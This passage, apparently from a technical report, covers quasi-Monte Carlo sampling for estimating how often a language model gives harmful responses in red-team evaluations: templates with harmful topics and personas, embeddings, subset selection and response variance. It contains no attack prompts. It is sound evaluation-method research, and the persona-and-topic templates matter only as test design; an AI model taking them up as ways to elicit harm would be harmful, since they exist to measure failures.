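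Evaluators can try to put prompts that a model is likely to treat alike close together in the cube, even without knowing in advance which prompts are harmful. Owen describes a similar choice in simulating a random path. A program can draw the path one step at a time, or draw the endpoint first, then fill in the middle. Both give the right distribution, but drawing the endpoint first lets the first few coordinates determine the path's rough shape, which helps when the integrand depends mostly on that shape. For prompts, the first coordinates could determine broad features such as the topic. This ordering also helps because many constructions spread the points most evenly in their first coordinates.

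### Templates

The most direct map fills in a template. The evaluator lists the factors that make up a prompt, gives every option a probability, and cuts each coordinate's interval into pieces of those lengths. A template with five factors might look like this:

| Coordinate | Factor | Options |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Topic | fraud (0 to 1/4), harassment (1/4 to 1/2), malware (1/2 to 3/4), drugs (3/4 to 1) |
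| x₂ | Language | English (0 to 1/2), Spanish (1/2 to 3/4), Hindi (3/4 to 1) |
| x₃ | Tone | polite (0 to 5/16), neutral (5/16 to 11/16), hostile (11/16 to 1) |
| x₄ | Persona | none (0 to 1/2), teacher (1/2 to 3/4), novelist (3/4 to 1) |
| x₅ | Length | 10 × 20^x₅ words, from 10 to 200 |

The point (0.10, 0.80, 0.90, 0.60, 0.50) gives a hostile request about fraud, in Hindi, about 45 words long, from a user who claims to be a teacher.

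With 1,024 scrambled Sobol' points, exactly 256 prompts concern fraud and exactly 128 concern fraud in English. In a random sample, the second count would typically be off by about 11. Suppose the model always fails on hostile fraud requests in Hindi and never on anything else. These requests fill a box of volume 1/4 × 1/4 × 5/16 = 20/1,024, so the harm rate is 1.95%. The first three Sobol' coordinates have t = 1, which means the points balance boxes as small as 2/1,024. The harmful box splits into two balanced boxes, of volumes 16/1,024 and 4/1,024, which contain exactly 16 and 4 points in every scramble. The estimate therefore has no error, whereas random sampling would have a standard error of 0.43 percentage points.

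The guarantee weakens quickly as more features matter at once. If the model fails only when the user also claims to be a teacher, the harmful box has volume 5/1,024. The first four coordinates have t = 3, so the guarantee covers only boxes with a volume of at least 8/1,024.

#### Unordered and dependent factors

Topics and languages have no natural order. Any order reproduces P, but it is better to put options that elicit harm side by side. In the one-dimensional case, the standard error was at most j/(2n) when harm filled j separate intervals. With 1,024 prompts, that limit is 0.15 percentage points if three harmful topics are scattered among ten, and 0.05 if the three are neighbors. The evaluator can sort the options by how much harm each seems likely to elicit. A wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

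Categories also have the advantage that the boundary between two options always runs parallel to the axes. If harm depends only on the categories, the integrand therefore has finite Hardy–Krause variation, which most harm verdicts lack.

Real factors are rarely independent. Suppose half of harassment requests are hostile but only a quarter of other requests are, so the overall share is still 5/16. The program then has to pick the topic first and divide the interval for x₃ based on that topic, so that x₃ = 0.6 means hostile for a harassment request but not for a fraud request. This reproduces P, but the effect of x₃ now depends on x₁, and quasi-Monte Carlo handles such joint effects less well than separate ones.

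It is better to give combinations of factors that make no sense a probability of zero when cutting the intervals than to draw the factors independently and discard those combinations. Discarding leaves fewer than n prompts, which are no longer evenly spread, and Owen points out that the decision to accept or reject adds a jump to the integrand. Each coordinate also has to control the same choice in every prompt, which takes more careful programming than random sampling does.

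The program should make these choices itself instead of asking a language model to "pick a random topic". *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports that models sample poorly from a stated distribution, and warns that prompts generated this way will differ systematically from the specification.

#### What the factors leave out

The five factors don't fully determine a prompt's text, so if a language model writes out each prompt, its random word choices add variance. The randomness of the tested model's responses adds more, and spreading the points evenly over the factors can't remove either. Suppose the factors explain a share r of the variance of the verdicts. Even if the points average over the factors perfectly, the variance from the remaining share, 1 − r, shrinks only like 1/n, so the variance ratio is at most 1/(1 − r). With r = 1/2, 1,024 evenly spread prompts give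 at most the precision of 2,048 random ones. One can also spread a language model's word choices evenly, as *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) does when drawing several responses from a model.

A more serious weakness is that P is now the distribution of filled-in templates. People write prompts with typos, irrelevant detail and long histories, none of which is in the table. The test may measure the harm rate for the template very precisely, but that rate could be far from the rate for prompts people write.

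### Embeddings and learned maps

An evaluator who has a large sample of real prompts can try to learn a map from them. The evaluator usually starts by converting each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers, often hundreds, that a neural network assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embeddings form a cloud of points, and the evaluator then looks for a transport map, which sends uniformly distributed points in the cube to points distributed like the cloud.

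Several kinds of generative model can supply one. A normalizing flow is a chain of invertible neural-network layers. In flow matching, a network learns a velocity for every position and time, and points that follow it drift from a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, to the target. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data, and its denoising has a deterministic version that likewise carries each starting point along a fixed path. With flow matching or diffusion, the procedure for red teaming would be:

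1. Generate scrambled Sobol' points.
2. Convert each coordinate to a value from the simple distribution.
3. Move each point along its path to a position in the embedding space.
4. Turn that position into text and send the text to the tested model.

The first three steps work well on numerical test problems. *Diffusion Quasi-Monte Carlo* (Chen and Yu, 2026) estimated an average over a two-dimensional mixture of two bell curves. With 8,192 points and a correction for errors in the map, the typical error was 0.002, compared with about 0.08 for random points with the same correction. The error was therefore 40 times smaller, and the variance about 1,600 times smaller.

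Their largest problem, reconstructing a simulated fluid flow from sparse measurements, had 40,960 dimensions. The Sobol' software supports only 21,201, so they used two separately scrambled blocks. With 256 samples, the even spread reduced the random variation of one accuracy measure by 47–66% and of another by 28–51%. It didn't reduce the variation of a third measure, which depends on fine detail. Computing time rose by about 3%. A large number of dimensions evidently doesn't rule out a gain, though these results concern averages of smoothly varying fields, not yes-or-no verdicts on text.

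#### Errors in the map

A learned map is never exact, so the evaluator samples from some other distribution, Q, and the estimate converges to the harm rate under Q. *Flow Matching Transport for Quasi-Monte Carlo Integration* (Zeng and Chen, 2026) shows the effect on mixtures of bell curves in two and 30 dimensions and on a banana-shaped distribution. The error at first fell faster than with random points, and almost as fast as 1/n in two dimensions. It then leveled off because the remaining error came from the map.

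If Q puts 1% of the probability on the wrong prompts, the estimated harm rate can be off by as much as one percentage point, because h(x) lies between 0 and 1. That would be half of a 2% harm rate, and more than twice the standard error of an estimate from 1,024 random prompts. Adding prompts doesn't reduce this bias, and comparing replicates with different seeds doesn't reveal it, because they all share the same map.

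In principle, the evaluator can remove the bias by multiplying each verdict by P(x)/Q(x), the factor by which the map under-represents that prompt. Zeng and Chen found that the error kept falling with these weights. But the weights require a formula for P, and an evaluator with a collection of real prompts has only a sample from P. The weights also become unstable in high dimensions. Chen and Yu left the bias uncorrected when they used images with 784 pixels, because a few weights dominated all the others.

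Turning a position back into text causes another problem, because most positions in an embedding space are not the embedding of any text. A decoder has to produce text with a nearby embedding, and its mistakes change Q again. Using the nearest real prompt avoids unnatural text but makes some prompts more likely to be picked than others. For example, a prompt with a near-duplicate is picked about half as often as it would be without one.

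Neither team tried its method on text. The closest work with text embeddings is the benchmark study *Coresets Before Score Sets*, which chose among existing prompts and so did not need to decode anything.

### Choosing a subset of a pool

Collecting prompts usually takes much less effort than testing them, so an evaluator might gather a pool of N prompts from P and look for the m prompts that best represent it. The usual measure of how well a subset matches a pool of embeddings is a kernel discrepancy, also known as the maximum mean discrepancy. Measures based on boxes are of little use here.

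A kernel k(x, y) is a measure of similarity between two prompts. A common choice is exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls toward 0 as they move apart, at a distance set by σ. For a pool x₁, …, x_N and a subset y₁, …, y_m, Kirk (2026), in *A Bayesian Approach to Low-Discrepancy Subset Selection*, gives the squared discrepancy as

D² = (1/N²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/mN) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ),

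where each sum runs over all pairs. D is small when the subset's prompts resemble the pool but not one another.

Suppose the kernel is 1 for two prompts on the same topic and 0 otherwise. Then D² is the sum, over topics, of the squared difference between the topic's share of the pool and its share of the subset. If the pool is 60% fraud and 40% harassment, D² is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 for a subset with one prompt of each kind and 0 for a subset with three fraud and two harassment prompts. Matching topic shares is therefore a crude version of the method, and a kernel on embeddings extends it to finer similarities between prompts.

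As Chen, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stationary MMD Points*, the discrepancy limits the error in the same way as the Koksma–Hlawka inequality:

|average of h over the subset − average over the pool| ≤ ‖h‖ × D,

where the norm ‖h‖ measures how rough h is in terms of the kernel. This looks useful, but Bae, Noh and Sutherland (2024) point out in *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning* that for a continuous kernel, a function that jumps between 0 and 1 has an infinite norm. On a finite pool, some smooth function always passes through the verdicts, but its norm is enormous if two nearly identical prompts get opposite verdicts. The bound is therefore worth something only if the harm probability changes gradually with meaning.

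The pool also limits accuracy, because its harm rate differs from μ. If μ is 2% and the pool has 10,000 prompts, the typical difference is 0.14 percentage points, and no choice of subset can remove it.

#### How to find a good subset

There are about 5 × 10⁴⁹ ways to choose 25 prompts from 1,000. Kirk proved that finding the best subset is NP-hard in general, so probably no fast method always finds it, and evaluators have to settle for a good subset.

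Kernel herding picks one prompt at a time. After L picks, it takes the prompt with the highest value of

(average similarity to the pool) − (sum of similarities to the L earlier picks)/(L + 1).

With the topic kernel and the pool that is 60% fraud, herding picks a fraud prompt first, because fraud scores 0.6 and harassment 0.4. For the second pick, fraud scores 0.6 − 1/2 = 0.1 and harassment still scores 0.4, so herding picks harassment. The next three picks are fraud, harassment and fraud, and the five picks match the pool's topic proportions exactly. Bae and colleagues quote a bound on herding's error that falls like 1/L for functions with a finite norm. But according to Chen, Karvonen and colleagues, little is known about herding except with especially simple kernels.

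Support points use distance instead of a kernel. The method moves all the points at once, pulling them toward the pool and pushing them apart. The proven error rate in d dimensions is n^(−1/2) (log n)^(−1/(2d)), only slightly better than the n^(−1/2) of random sampling. For n = 1,024 and d = 10, the logarithmic factor is 0.91. The points may not match real prompts, so they would have to be decoded into text.

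Kernel thinning repeatedly splits a large pool into two similar halves and keeps one. It provably converges faster than random sampling, but it can be slow to run. Chen, Karvonen and colleagues tested it on a two-dimensional mixture of ten bell curves, where choosing 100 points took over 3,000 seconds. Their own method, which moves points step by step to reduce the discrepancy, took about 20 seconds, but it produces points outside the pool. With their setting, kernel thinning needs 64n² candidates to choose n points, so choosing 1,024 prompts would require about 67 million.

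The simplest alternative is to start with a random subset and keep making the swap that reduces the discrepancy most. In *Optimizing Kernel Discrepancies via Subset Selection*, Chen, Clément and colleagues (2025) used swaps to choose evenly spread points in a cube from the first 10 million Sobol' points. In three dimensions, their best 50 points had a star discrepancy of 0.060, compared with 0.097 for the first 50 Sobol' points. With 2,000 points, the selected and Sobol' sets were almost equal (0.0050 and 0.0052), and with 1,000 points in five dimensions, the selected set was slightly worse. They suspect that a longer search would improve the larger sets. For now, selection looks most promising for tests of perhaps 50 to 200 prompts, but these results come from geometric problems in a few dimensions, while prompt embeddings have hundreds.

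### Why the subset needs randomness

Suppose an evaluator uses herding to choose 1,024 prompts from a pool of 102,400. Running the algorithm again gives the same 1,024, so the other 101,376 prompts had no chance of entering the test. If the model behaves unusually badly on some of them, the estimate is wrong by a fixed amount, and the evaluator can't tell from the data how large the error is. Sending the same prompts again measures only how much the model's responses to them vary.

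Starting a swap search from different random subsets doesn't solve this. The resulting subsets differ, but prompts no longer have equal chances of selection, and a prompt far from the rest may never be selected. If such prompts are harmful, all the runs miss them, and close agreement between runs would be misleading.

The estimate is unbiased if every prompt has the same chance of selection. For example, dividing the pool into 512 groups of 200 similar prompts and drawing two at random from each gives every prompt a 1% chance and keeps the sample spread out. The pairs can also be used to estimate the standard error, which is about √d/1,024 if the two verdicts differ in d of the groups. Suppose the test finds 20 harmful responses. If they fall in 20 different groups, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points, about the same as for random sampling. If eight groups contain two each and four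 groups contain one, it is 0.20 points, and the grouping has cut the variance by about a factor of five.

An evaluator could form the groups with a Hilbert curve, a line that winds through every part of a box while keeping nearby stretches of the line close together in space. Owen describes simulation methods that use one to sort points in several dimensions. The evaluator could compress the embeddings to a few dimensions, sort the pool along the curve and cut the list into blocks of 200. The sorted list also maps a single coordinate exactly to the pool, like the numbered list at the start, so a randomly shifted grid would also work. With either method, the gain depends on whether neighbors in the list tend to get the same verdict.

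### Stratified sampling by harm category

Any of these methods has to compete with stratified sampling by harm category, which needs no embeddings and no special points. If category c makes up a share w_c of both P and the sample, and has harm rate μ_c, the variance of the estimate is

Σ w_c μ_c(1 − μ_c) / n.

Apart from rounding, this variance is never more than that of random sampling. But with harm rates of 0%, 0%, 1% and 7% in four equally sized categories, it was only slightly less.

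Stratification can do better by giving more prompts to the categories where verdicts vary most and reweighting the results by w_c. The best number of prompts for a category is proportional to w_c √(μ_c(1 − μ_c)). In the four-category example, this would lower the standard error from 0.43 to 0.28 percentage points, equivalent to about 2.5 times as many random prompts. But the rule requires the harm rates that the test is meant to estimate. It would give no prompts to the two categories at 0%, which would be a serious mistake if those rates were only guesses.

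Allocating a sample poorly across groups can make an estimate less accurate than simple random sampling would. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of sampling film reviews to estimate how often a small language model misjudges their sentiment. One method grouped reviews by the model's confidence. With 200 reviews from a set of 50,000, it found 79 errors on average, compared with 22 for simple random sampling, which is what the model's 11% error rate implies. But the confidence-based method's estimates of the error rate were often less accurate than those from simple random sampling.

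In the five-factor template, scrambled Sobol' points already stratify prompts proportionally by each of topic, language, tone and persona. When only hostile fraud requests in Hindi cause harm, the standard error is 0.43 percentage points with random sampling, 0.42 with stratification by topic alone, and zero with the Sobol' points.

But an evaluator could also get an exact answer by stratifying by all four categorical factors together. They have 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations, and with these probabilities each combination's share of the 1,024 prompts is a whole number. The answer would stay exact if the harm also required the teacher persona, whereas the Sobol' points offer no guarantee in that case. Splitting length into ten bands would raise the number of combinations to 1,080, more than the number of prompts, and make full stratification impossible. Sobol' points are therefore useful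 mainly when the features have too many combinations to give each its own group within the available number of prompts, and when most of the harm depends on only a few features at a time.

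## Evenly spread samples from a language model

A template's factors do not determine the exact wording of each prompt or the tested model's responses. A program picks both at random, one token at a time, using a language model's probabilities. A single number between 0 and 1 is enough to determine a text, so the program can also pick a batch of texts spread evenly over what the model might write.

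### One number for each text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Arithmetic coding, a data compression method, uses these probabilities to assign every possible text its own section of the interval from 0 to 1, whose length equals the text's probability.

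Take a model with only three tokens, A, B and C, that writes texts of two tokens. The first token is A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2. The probabilities of A, B and C as the second token are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 after A; 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 after B; and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 after C. Dividing the interval by the first token, and each piece by the second, gives:

| First token | Second token A | Second token B | Second token C |
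|---|---|---|---|
| A (0 to 0.50) | 0 to 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| B (0.50 to 0.80) | 0.50 to 0.56 | 0.56 to 0.71 | 0.71 to 0.80 |
| C (0.80 to 1) | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.95 to 1 |

Suppose the number is u = 0.62. Adding up the first-token probabilities in order gives the cumulative distribution 0.5, 0.8, 1. Inverting it means finding the token whose piece contains u, which is B because 0.62 lies between 0.5 and 0.8. The program then rescales u to its position within that piece, (0.62 − 0.5)/0.3 = 0.4. Under the probabilities that apply after B, positions between 0.2 and 0.7 give B again, so the text is BB. The program needs only the probabilities that ordinary sampling uses, and it never has to list all the texts, which would be impossible with a real vocabulary.

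If u is uniformly random, it lands in each text's stretch with that text's probability, so the result is an ordinary sample from the model. To draw ten texts, the program can use a randomly shifted grid of ten numbers spaced 0.1 apart. Each text is still an exact sample, but the ten texts always include five that start with A, three that start with B and two that start with C. With ten independent samples, there is about an 11% chance that none would start with C.

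An opening with probability p appears np times among n texts, rounded up or down, and a text with probability below 1/n never appears twice. If a judge flags only AC and CA, which together have probability 0.2, the estimate from ten evenly spaced numbers is exactly 20% for every shift. With ten independent samples, the standard error would be 12.6 percentage points.

An evaluator can use this sampler on a model that writes red-team prompts, on the model being tested, or on both.

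### Measured gains

Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Arithmetic Sampling*. They tested it on a small model they had trained to translate from English into French or Romanian and to summarize news articles. They scored each output by how many words or word pairs it shared with a reference text, and estimated the model's average score on each input. They repeated each estimate 100 times, for 100 inputs per task, to see how much it varied. Evenly spread samples always gave a lower standard deviation than independent ones, and with about 16 samples it was half as large. Sixteen evenly spread samples therefore gave about as precise an estimate as 64 independent ones. Spreading the samples evenly added no appreciable computing time.

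The gain was most visible at low temperature. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is, and at low values a few texts have most of the probability. Each of these texts then takes up a long stretch of the interval, which suits a grid.

*QuasiMoTTo* compares three ways of choosing the numbers. Its lattice sampler is the randomly shifted grid. The stratified sampler cuts the interval into k equal pieces and draws one number independently from each. The token-level Sobol' sampler gives every token position its own coordinate, so a text of 32 tokens uses one 32-dimensional point. The paper tests the samplers on arithmetic puzzles, mazes, Sudoku and patterns in rows of numbers, and measures pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. The lattice sampler matched the pass@k of independent attempts with 25–47% fewer samples. The other two also helped,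 but less. Neighboring numbers in stratified samples can still fall close together, and the token-level points balance each position separately rather than whole texts.

If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, and the sampler draws each attempt from the model's exact distribution, pass@k cannot exceed the smaller of kp and 1. The lattice sampler came close to this limit, so batches with an average of at most one success seldom contained two. This improves the estimate of an average only moderately. For example, if p = 1/32 and k = 16, a batch has 0.5 successes on average. If no batch has more than one, the variance of the estimated success rate is about half that of independent sampling.

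These results concern one input at a time, so in red teaming they correspond to estimating the harm probability h(x) of a single prompt. They don't show how well the method averages over different prompts, and none of the scores was a harm verdict. The *QuasiMoTTo* models had only 0.8 to 2 billion parameters and wrote at most 280 tokens per answer.

#### Measures that depend on the whole batch

Even spacing leaves the expected value of an average unchanged, but it can change measures that depend on the batch as a whole. *Quasi-Random Multi-Sample Inference for Large Language Models* (Amballa, Parashar and colleagues, 2024) had models solve each problem 40 times and took the most common answer. On grade-school math problems, evenly spaced numbers raised the accuracy of that answer by 4.75 percentage points for one model and 3.25 for another.

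Evenly spread sampling can raise the success rate in red-teaming studies that count a prompt as a success if any of k attempts works. With a 1% chance of harm per response, 50 independent attempts produce at least one harmful response 39.5% of the time, while evenly spread attempts could do so up to 50% of the time. An evaluator who wants to know how often users would get a harmful response by retrying a prompt should use independent attempts for this measure, because users' retries are independent.

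Standard formulas for pass@k also assume independence. *QuasiMoTTo* replaces them with a method that reuses parts of the grid. Taking every second number from a shifted grid of eight gives a shifted grid of four, so one batch of eight attempts gives two unbiased estimates of pass@4. The two estimates share the same random shift, so comparing them can't replace comparing independent replicates as a way to measure error.

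### Close numbers share opening words

Numbers that are close together usually give texts with the same opening words, but those texts can mean very different things. Prompts with the same meaning but different first words may come from numbers that are far apart. Among 1,024 generated prompts, the grid guarantees almost exactly the right number that begin "How do I", but does much less to balance the topics that come later in the sentence.

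The grid also quickly stops spreading samples evenly as a text gets longer. Once an opening has a probability of 1/1,024 or less, at most one of 1,024 grid points falls in its stretch, so the grid no longer balances the choices that follow. If a typical token has probability 1/4, this happens after five tokens.

In *DecompressionLM*, Hong and You (2026) asked a model for legal concepts 2,048 times per run, using evenly spread numbers (shifted van der Corput points) in some runs and independent random numbers in others. The evenly spread runs found about as many concepts as the random ones, averaging 164 against 162 with outputs of up to 16 tokens and 357 against 358 with up to 32. They overlapped more with one another at 16 tokens, where two evenly spread runs shared 31.6% of the concepts that either had found, compared with 27.9% for two random runs. At 32 tokens, the figures were 29.3%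 and 28.1%, a difference smaller than the variation among pairs of runs.

An evaluator can make better use of the opening words by having the generator start each prompt with a topic label, such as "fraud", and deleting the label before the test. The first few tokens then determine the topic, so the grid gives every topic close to its exact share of the prompts.

Responses may suit the method better than prompts, because refusals often begin with stock phrases. If the opening words show whether a response will be harmful, the harmful responses fill a few long stretches of the interval. The opening words are less likely to show this when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. As with the options in a template, evaluators can put the tokens in any order along the interval. Amballa and colleagues used a random order and suggest one that places tokens with similar meanings together.

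### Prompt variance and response variance

To find the limit that random responses put on evenly spread prompts, the evaluator can split the variance of a single verdict, μ(1 − μ), into two parts. Write E for an average over the prompt distribution P. The variance of the harm probability from prompt to prompt is

Var(h) = E[h²] − μ².

For a given prompt, a verdict has variance h(1 − h), and the average of this over prompts is

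E[h(1 − h)] = μ − E[h²].

Adding the two equations cancels E[h²] and leaves

μ(1 − μ) = Var(h) + E[h(1 − h)].

Var(h) is the prompt variance, and E[h(1 − h)] is the response variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the same split to benchmark scores and calls the variance between questions "immutable" because it is a property of the population the questions come from. Its contribution to the error is also immutable when the draws are independent. Evenly spread prompts reduce this contribution but do not change the response variance.

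Suppose 4% of prompts cause harm half the time and the rest never do, so μ = 2%. Then E[h²] = 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, the prompt variance is 0.01 − 0.0004 = 0.0096, and the response variance is 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.0100. Even if the spacing removes all the error from the choice of prompts, the variance of the estimate falls only from 0.0196/n to 0.0100/n, a factor of 1.96. With 1,024 prompts, the standard error falls from 0.44 to 0.31 percentage points.

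If a fraction of prompts all have the same harm probability h and the rest have none, the highest possible variance ratio is (1 − μ)/(1 − h). At a harm rate of 2%, this gives:

| Prompts that can cause harm | Harm probability of each | Prompt variance | Response variance | Highest variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 0.0196 | 0 | no limit |
| 4% | 50% | 0.0096 | 0.0100 | 1.96 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.0016 | 0.0180 | 1.09 |
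| 100% | 2% | 0 | 0.0196 | 1 |

#### How much responses vary in practice

Tests of refusals suggest the response variance can be substantial. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and a judge labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1, between 12.6% and 23.6% of the requests, depending on the model, got different labels across five tries. The highest rate was for Llama 3.1 8B, which refused about 79% of the time across all temperatures, so a large share of the requests it didn't reliably refuse must have had mixed outcomes. Even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token, 4.9–12.0% of requests got different labels because of small computing differences and an inconsistent judge.

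The mix of responses also varied by topic. In a separate analysis of Llama that used a different judge and pooled all temperatures, no single label covered at least 80% of the responses for 89% of copyright requests, while one did for every self-harm request. Spacing prompts evenly can therefore probably help less for copyright than for self-harm.

The earlier finding by Angell and colleagues, that 74% of requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, suggests the same conclusion. If most of a model's harmful answers come from prompts that each produce them very rarely, nearly all the variance comes from the responses.

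Results on programming problems leave more room for improvement. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems. For the 14 models with consistent settings, differences between problems accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance of a single result, with a median of 74%. Perfectly even spacing of problems could then reduce the variance by a factor of 2.4 to 20, with a median of about 4. But the temperature was only 0.3, and the response variance would probably be larger at the higher temperatures that many deployed models use.

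When an evaluator compares two models on the same prompts, much of the prompt variance cancels, because similar models tend to fail on similar prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) examined such comparisons on many benchmarks and found that response variance was typically larger than the remaining prompt variance at temperatures from 0.7 to 1. On one code benchmark, prompt variance was larger at a temperature of 0.2. Wherever response variance is larger, even perfectly spaced prompts remove less than half the variance of the estimated difference.

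Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce response variance because it tests a different model. In the 4% example, if the model always picked the most likely token, each borderline prompt might either always fail or never fail. The harm rate could then be anything from 0% to 4%, and the estimate could be very precise but wrong for the model people use.

### Several responses per prompt

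An evaluator can also reduce the response variance by averaging m responses to each prompt. Let G be the factor by which even spacing reduces the contribution of the prompt variance, with G = 1 for random prompts. With n prompts and independent responses,

Var(μ̂) = [Var(h)/G + E[h(1 − h)]/m] / n.

For a fixed number of prompts, spreading them evenly can reduce variance by a larger factor when each prompt gets more responses. In the 4% example, with m responses per prompt, the variance with random prompts is at most 1 + 0.96m times the variance with spread prompts. This limit is 1.96 for one response per prompt, 4.84 for four and 10.6 for ten.

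But the evaluator could have used those responses to test new prompts. Testing nm random prompts once each gives a variance of 0.0196/(nm), while testing n perfectly spaced prompts m times each gives 0.0100/(nm). The first variance is 1.96 times the second for any m. If new prompts take no extra effort to write, the evaluator should take one response per prompt, whether the prompts are random or evenly spread.

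#### Dividing a budget

Repeats become worthwhile when prompts are expensive, for example because experts write them. Let c_p be the cost of a new prompt and c_r the cost of obtaining and judging one response. A budget then has to cover n(c_p + m c_r). Minimizing the variance for a fixed budget gives

m = √(G × E[h(1 − h)] × c_p / (Var(h) × c_r)).

With G = 1, this is the formula Zhou and colleagues give for repeated runs on a benchmark. The extra factor √G means that each prompt needs more responses when the prompts are evenly spread, because the responses then cause a larger share of the error.

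Suppose a prompt costs ten times as much as a response and, as an illustration, G = 10. In the 4% example, the best m is about 3 for random prompts and about 10 for evenly spread ones. The rows below all have the same total cost, 11,264 times the cost of one response:

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Standard error, random prompts | Standard error, evenly spread prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.44 points | 0.33 points |
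| 512 | 12 | 0.45 points | 0.19 points |
| 256 | 34 | 0.62 points | 0.22 points |

The best design for random prompts, about 870 prompts with three responses each, has a standard error of 0.39 points. The table slightly understates the standard errors for smaller sets of evenly spread prompts, because G usually falls as the number of points falls. If G were only 5 with 512 prompts, the standard error would be 0.23 points, still well below the 0.33 for 1,024 prompts with one response each.

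To use the formula, the evaluator needs rough values for both variances, which a pilot with two responses per prompt can provide. The two verdicts on a prompt differ with probability 2h(1 − h), so half the share of prompts with differing verdicts estimates the response variance. Subtracting this from μ̂(1 − μ̂) gives the prompt variance, if the pilot prompts are a random sample. The pilot can't be very small at low harm rates, since 200 prompts would produce only about four disagreements in the 4% example.

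In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divide a fixed budget between running new tasks and rerunning only selected ones, and use the disagreements between runs to bound the error. On a programming benchmark with a budget of 1,100 outputs, their intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

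### Spreading prompts and responses together

The limit of 1.96 assumes that responses are independent. An evaluator who controls the tested model's sampler can remove this limit by adding one coordinate, u, to the cube. The first s coordinates still determine the prompt, and u determines the response through arithmetic coding. Apart from any randomness in the judge, the verdict then depends only on these s + 1 coordinates, so no separate response variance remains.

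In a favorable version of the 4% example, one coordinate determines the prompt, the harmful prompts occupy the interval from 0 to 0.04, and their responses are harmful whenever u is below 1/2. The harmful region is a rectangle of area 0.02. With 1,024 scrambled Sobol' points in two dimensions, the rectangle always contains 20 or 21 points, so the standard error is 0.05 percentage points. If only the prompts are evenly spaced, the standard error is 0.31 percentage points, because about 41 prompts fall in the harmful interval and each has an independent 50% chance of getting a harmful response.

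This works so well because the same half of the response interval is harmful for every prompt. The extra coordinate would help much less if harmful responses were scattered over many short stretches or were in a different place for each prompt. The order of the tokens can affect where harmful responses fall, so the evaluator could, for example, place tokens that commonly open a refusal at one end of the interval for every prompt.

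Evaluators who already take several responses per prompt can spread them over a separate shifted grid for each prompt. If the numbers that produce harmful responses form a single stretch covering half the interval, two evenly spaced numbers always give one harmful response, which removes the response variance. If the stretch has length 0.01, two evenly spaced numbers are hardly better than two independent ones. As with prompts, the gain is large only when m responses include, on average, about one harmful response or more.

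If the judge can decide from the first token alone, the evaluator doesn't have to sample responses. Miller recommends calculating h(x) exactly from the model's probabilities for that token, which removes the response variance. This suits multiple-choice questions, but a harmful answer usually takes more than one token to recognize.

### Access to the sampler

Arithmetic coding requires the full list of next-token probabilities at every step and control over which token comes next. Evaluators have both for models they run on their own computers, as do developers for their own models. Companies that offer a model only through an online interface often give much less control. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, users couldn't even set the temperature of OpenAI's o4-mini. An outside evaluator of such a model can still use an open model to write evenly spread prompts, but has to accept independent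 responses and the limit that comes with them.

A standard 64-bit floating-point number has about 53 binary digits of precision. If each token uses two, they run out after about 26 tokens, and the program has to supply new random digits for the rest of the text. This does little harm to the even spread, because 1,024 grid points balance only about the first ten digits.

Publishing the random shift doesn't guarantee that others can reproduce the texts. Hong and You got identical results on one machine with fixed software, but warn that different graphics processors can give slightly different probabilities. If such a difference moves a boundary past the chosen number, the program picks a different token, and the rest of the text can change completely.

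## Abrupt changes in harm and the number of prompt features that matter

In Owen's tests on engineering functions, scrambled Sobol' points cut the variance by a factor of two million for one function and only 3.4 for another. Where a harm-rate estimate falls in this range depends on how abruptly harm changes from prompt to prompt and on how many prompt features must act together to cause it.

### A diagonal boundary

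Suppose prompts vary only in how specific the request is (x₁) and how hostile its tone is (x₂), each on a scale from 0 to 1. The model always fails when x₁ + x₂ is above 1.8 and never fails otherwise. The harmful prompts fill a right triangle in one corner of the unit square, with two sides of length 0.2, so the harm rate is 0.2²/2 = 2%.

To find the part of the Hardy–Krause variation that comes from both coordinates together, we divide the cube's two dimensions into a grid of small squares. For each square, we add the verdicts at the top-right and bottom-left corners, subtract the verdicts at the other two corners, and take the absolute value. We then add up these values over all the squares. This part of the variation is the least upper bound of the totals as the grid gets finer.

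If each short side of the triangle is m squares long, there are m squares with only their top-right corner in the harmful region. Each contributes 1, so the total is at least m. Since m grows without limit as the grid gets finer, the variation is infinite. For a harmful rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, a square that straddles a side has two corners inside the rectangle, and their contributions cancel. Only the squares that contain a corner of the rectangle count, so the total never exceeds 4.

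The Koksma–Hlawka inequality therefore gives no bound for the triangle. Owen notes that the same is generally true of any yes-or-no function of two or more variables unless the boundaries of its region are parallel to the axes. The guarantees for scrambled nets still hold because they require only a finite variance.

Infinite variation doesn't have to mean a large error. Divide the square into 32 × 32 = 1,024 cells and put one random point in each. In 15 cells, every point is harmful. The diagonal crosses 13 others, of which six are 82% harmful and seven are 8% harmful. Only these 13 cells add any uncertainty, and the variance of the number of harmful responses is

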